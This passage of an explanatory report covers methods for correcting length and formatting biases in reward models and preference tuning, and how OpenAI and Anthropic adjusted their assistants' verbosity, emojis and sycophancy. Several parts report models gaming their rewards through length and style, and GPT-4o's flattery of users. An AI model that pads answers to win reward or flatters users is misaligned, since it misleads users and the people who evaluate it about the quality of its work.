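In RLHF, a developer can discourage long answers by subtracting a small charge for each token from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. For example, a reward model might give a score of 2.0 to a 400-token answer and 1.6 to a 150-token answer to the same question.

| Charge per token | Long answer | Short answer | Favored |
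|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | Long |
| 0.001 | 1.60 | 1.45 | Long |
| 0.002 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Short |

A penalty of 0.0016 points per token cancels the longer answer's 0.4-point lead, because it has 250 extra tokens. Any larger penalty ranks the shorter answer first. The formula treats all tokens alike, so this corrects the ranking if the extra tokens were padding but makes it wrong if they explained when to see a doctor.

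*ODIN* (2024) reports that such a penalty improved the results of a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model at a given answer length. Raising $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, also kept answers short, but the model improved less.

A length penalty can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues ran RLHF on their small Llama model without a length penalty and with the penalty set at two levels. Without the penalty, the model's confidence and its accuracy on trivia stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty, rather than RLHF itself, caused the overconfidence and errors described earlier. The model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

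They attribute this to reward models favoring several superficial features at once. When longer answers stop earning higher rewards, training pushes the model toward features that still do, such as sounding confident. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting biases like these, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward, then checking whether confidence and flattery changed along with length.

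### Correcting DPO

DPO has no separate reward to subtract a charge from. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore added the charge to the training goal that DPO starts from:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Solving for the best model and rearranging gives the reward:

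$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + c(x)$$

As in ordinary DPO, the prompt-only term $c(x)$ cancels, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

The plus sign before the winner's length makes the model change less in response to a pair when the winner is longer, and more when the winner is shorter. This is because training pushes up the total in the brackets, and a longer winner already supplies part of that total.

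At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, which Park and colleagues used in one experiment, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27, and one whose winner is 100 tokens shorter starts with a weight of 0.73.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In Anthropic's collection of dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. Training on these dialogues with ordinary DPO made the model's answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the correction, its answers were only slightly longer than before preference tuning.

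GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the corrected models about as highly as the ordinary ones, even though it favors longer answers. Park and colleagues also compared corrected models with ordinary ones that a strong $\beta$ had kept equally brief. The corrected models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. Penalizing length therefore seems to reduce quality less than using a strong $\beta$ to limit how far training changes the model overall.

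Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, took a different approach and scored an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the preferred answer has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected answer has 200 tokens with an average of −1.2. A reward based on the average already ranks the preferred answer higher. A reward based on the total ranks it far lower, at −400 against −240, so training would have to inflate its probability to compensate.

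SimPO's loss compares the two averages and requires the winner to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval, adjusting win rates for length.

| Starting model | DPO | Length-regularized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
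| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

Dividing by length was essential to SimPO. Without this step, the first Mistral model's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

But SimPO didn't reliably produce shorter answers than DPO. The Llama 3 chat model's answers averaged 1,899 characters before preference tuning, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO. A Gemma model's answers grew by 17% under SimPO, from 1,571 characters to 1,833. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's answers were about as short as SimPO's, or slightly shorter. SimPO can limit growth in length, but it wouldn't by itself bring a wordy assistant's answers back to their 2023 length.

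### Scoring length separately

*ODIN* moves the correction into the reward model, which produces two scores, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length. During training the two scores together have to predict which answer people preferred. A second loss pulls them apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r_L, |y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is a correlation. The loss is lowest when $r_L$ is perfectly correlated with length and $r_Q$ is uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the assistant on $r_Q$ alone.

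The method cut the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy still differed greatly between the two kinds of pairs.

| Agreement with people when they chose | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that ODIN scored it higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation may not reflect this because it mixes answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt.

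Eight college students compared assistants trained with ODIN to ones trained using an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested. Each comparison paired models whose answers had matching average lengths, so verbosity can't explain the preference, but each covered only 60 prompts.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Newer research has extended these corrections to formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) deliberately trained a reward model on data biased toward formatting. The model chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. The paper's correction brought both figures close to 50%. Filtering out the biased examples also reduced the bias, but made the model worse at judging answers in general.

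Some corrections don't require retraining the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes one that acts while the model scores answers. *SteerRM* (2026) found that the internal features that detect formatting, such as the asterisks around bold text, carry over well from one reward model to another, so developers may be able to reuse a correction.

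Removing a bias can also reveal that a reward model relied on little else. *One Bias After Another* tested a length correction on math problems in which the correct answer was the wordy one. An Allen Institute reward model picked the correct answer 56.2% of the time before the correction and 75.5% after it. An older model, DeBERTa, fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, apparently because it had been picking those answers for their length.

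*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports the best recent result for length. It used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers a model writes to the same prompt. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescales the rewards within each group of answers ended at 1,178 tokens and raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8. The benchmark's judge strongly favors certain styles, so some of the gain may come from style rather than better content.

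*BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test based on real Arena votes. It keeps only pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. A reward model that favors longer answers would do badly. But a model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect overcorrection.

Most of this work uses small open models. The companies behind the best-known assistants rarely say whether they use these methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common way that models game their rewards.

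### Written rules

OpenAI's first Model Spec asked for thoroughness as well as efficiency. In the February 2025 revision, OpenAI tried to limit flattery while keeping the warmth and the lists. It told the assistant not to be sycophantic, but described the default manner as warm and empathetic and gave "neat bullet points" as an example of suitable formatting.

Anthropic's rules were stricter and changed often. The company publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares these prompts to warning signs, because each rule suggests something the model used to do.

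In May 2025, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 instructed the model never to open by calling a question good, great or fascinating. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, interprets this as a quick fix inspired by the GPT-4o flattery episode, which happened too late for Anthropic to retrain the model. Anthropic dropped the rule from the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, perhaps because training had made it unnecessary.

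In its 2025 prompts (*System Prompts*), Anthropic also instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to answer very simple questions concisely and complex ones thoroughly. The models were to avoid lists in casual conversations, reports and explanations unless the user asked for lists, and to use emojis only if the user requested them or had just used one. Willison (2026) dates the Haiku prompt to October 15, 2025.

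jsynowiec, in *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, judged that the rules against heavy formatting had settled by early 2026. They then changed again. The prompt for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, still kept bullets out of reports and explanations unless the user asked. The version for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) dates to September 1, allowed lists wherever they help with clarity. It ruled out formatting in friendly or emotional chats, because formatting can make a conversation feel too formal.

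By late 2026, Anthropic was also trying to correct Claude's prose style. The November 9 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) asks for brief answers and a high-level summary unless the user wants depth. It discourages asides between em dashes, colons that set up a reveal, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". The section on tone still asks for warmth but no longer mentions emojis, either because Claude had stopped overusing them or because Anthropic no longer minded.

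### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI said that GPT-4o used fewer emojis after its March 2025 update. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) was frustrated that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. Developers could try the new version, but at first only through a model name that OpenAI could reassign to another model without warning. Caoui's later counts suggest that any reduction in headers and bold type was small.

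With GPT-5, OpenAI tried more deliberately to change ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (August 7, 2025) described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis and subtler follow-up questions. OpenAI had built new tests for sycophancy and trained the model not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead it to do so.

OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke sycophancy fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The rate in ordinary conversations was presumably lower both before and after. OpenAI gave no figure for emojis. It warned that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied.

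The warning proved correct when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default and many users asked for the old model back. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 less formal because users said it felt too cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The change made the model say things like "good question" and "great start" more often. Three months earlier, Anthropic had told Claude never to start a response with that kind of praise.

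OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. "Good question" is mild praise, so the tests probably measured something more serious, such as endorsing a bad idea. It is reasonable to separate the two, but a model can then pass a sycophancy test and still sound effusive.

The backlash doesn't clearly show that people wanted flattery, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and several other models at the same time. People who had chosen a particular model for their work suddenly lost it, along with its tone.

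### Letting users choose

OpenAI also let people adjust the style themselves. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities for ChatGPT, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Developers using the API got a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels, separate from the setting for reasoning effort. In December 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each of which users could turn up or down.

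Separate controls fit the evidence on users' tastes better than a single default. Caoui estimates that nearly half of users dislike emojis, so any fixed amount will annoy many people. Someone may also want a warm assistant that writes in plain paragraphs, which a preset personality might not offer. Claude's apps have similar options for tone and formatting. But users have to find and use these settings, so the default still determines what most of them see.

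### Did the changes last?

GPT-5's brevity was real but limited. It was the tersest model in YapBench on single facts, but GPT-5.2 was wordier again four months later.

OpenAI announced fewer emojis in March 2025 and again that August, and PC World still presented fewer emojis as news when GPT-5.5 Instant came out in 2026. These repeated promises suggest that the early reductions were too small or didn't last. Without emoji counts for successive ChatGPT models, we can't tell which reduction made the most difference.

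Anthropic's written rules are hard to evaluate because they apply only in its own apps, but YapBench tested Claude through the API. A researcher could test the rules cheaply by sending the same questions to one Claude model with and without the published prompt that contains them, then counting the words, lists and emojis in the answers.

Without such a test, we have to rely on users' impressions. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers that "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on the rule against bullets, which came without a reason.

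This is one blogger's opinion, and training may have produced the same prose without the rule. But it fits *The Last Fingerprint*, which argues that a habit of structuring text survives when formatting is forbidden. It also resembles what Lamparth and colleagues found with length, where suppressing one feature encouraged another. Someone who only counted bullets would have concluded that the rule worked.

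A rule's effect can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's older prompt specified how many searches Claude should run for different kinds of question, while the Fable 5.1 prompt includes only an instruction to use as many as needed. Breunig suspects that the newer models had followed the exact numbers too literally. If so, a firm ban on bullets that only restrained an earlier Claude could have distorted a later one's writing.

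### When shorter is worse

Shorter answers can leave out things that users need. Participants in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* caught a model's wrong answers more often when the answers were medium length than when they were short. Anthropic's instruction to give only a summary saves time for someone who wants the gist, but it could hide a weak argument from someone who needs to check it.

Brevity can also lower a model's score, as on the clinical benchmark described earlier, where longer answers scored higher. A company that trains its assistant on checklists of this kind while telling it to be brief is also encouraging the long answers it wants to avoid.

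Checklists that subtract points for faults reduce the conflict. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, gives some items negative points and divides an answer's total by the positive points available. If an answer with 7 of 10 points also includes a harmful suggestion worth −3, its score falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Harmless padding doesn't lower the score unless the checklist includes it as a fault.

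A system with a length limit can also score well on a checklist. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system made of several cooperating AI agents. The agent that writes the answer is told to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and not to exceed 4,000. The system scored 0.627 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 0.590 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. That lead is small enough to be due to chance, and the system had other advantages, including search tools and specialist agents. Still, it scored about as well as a leading product with answers that a doctor could read in a few minutes.
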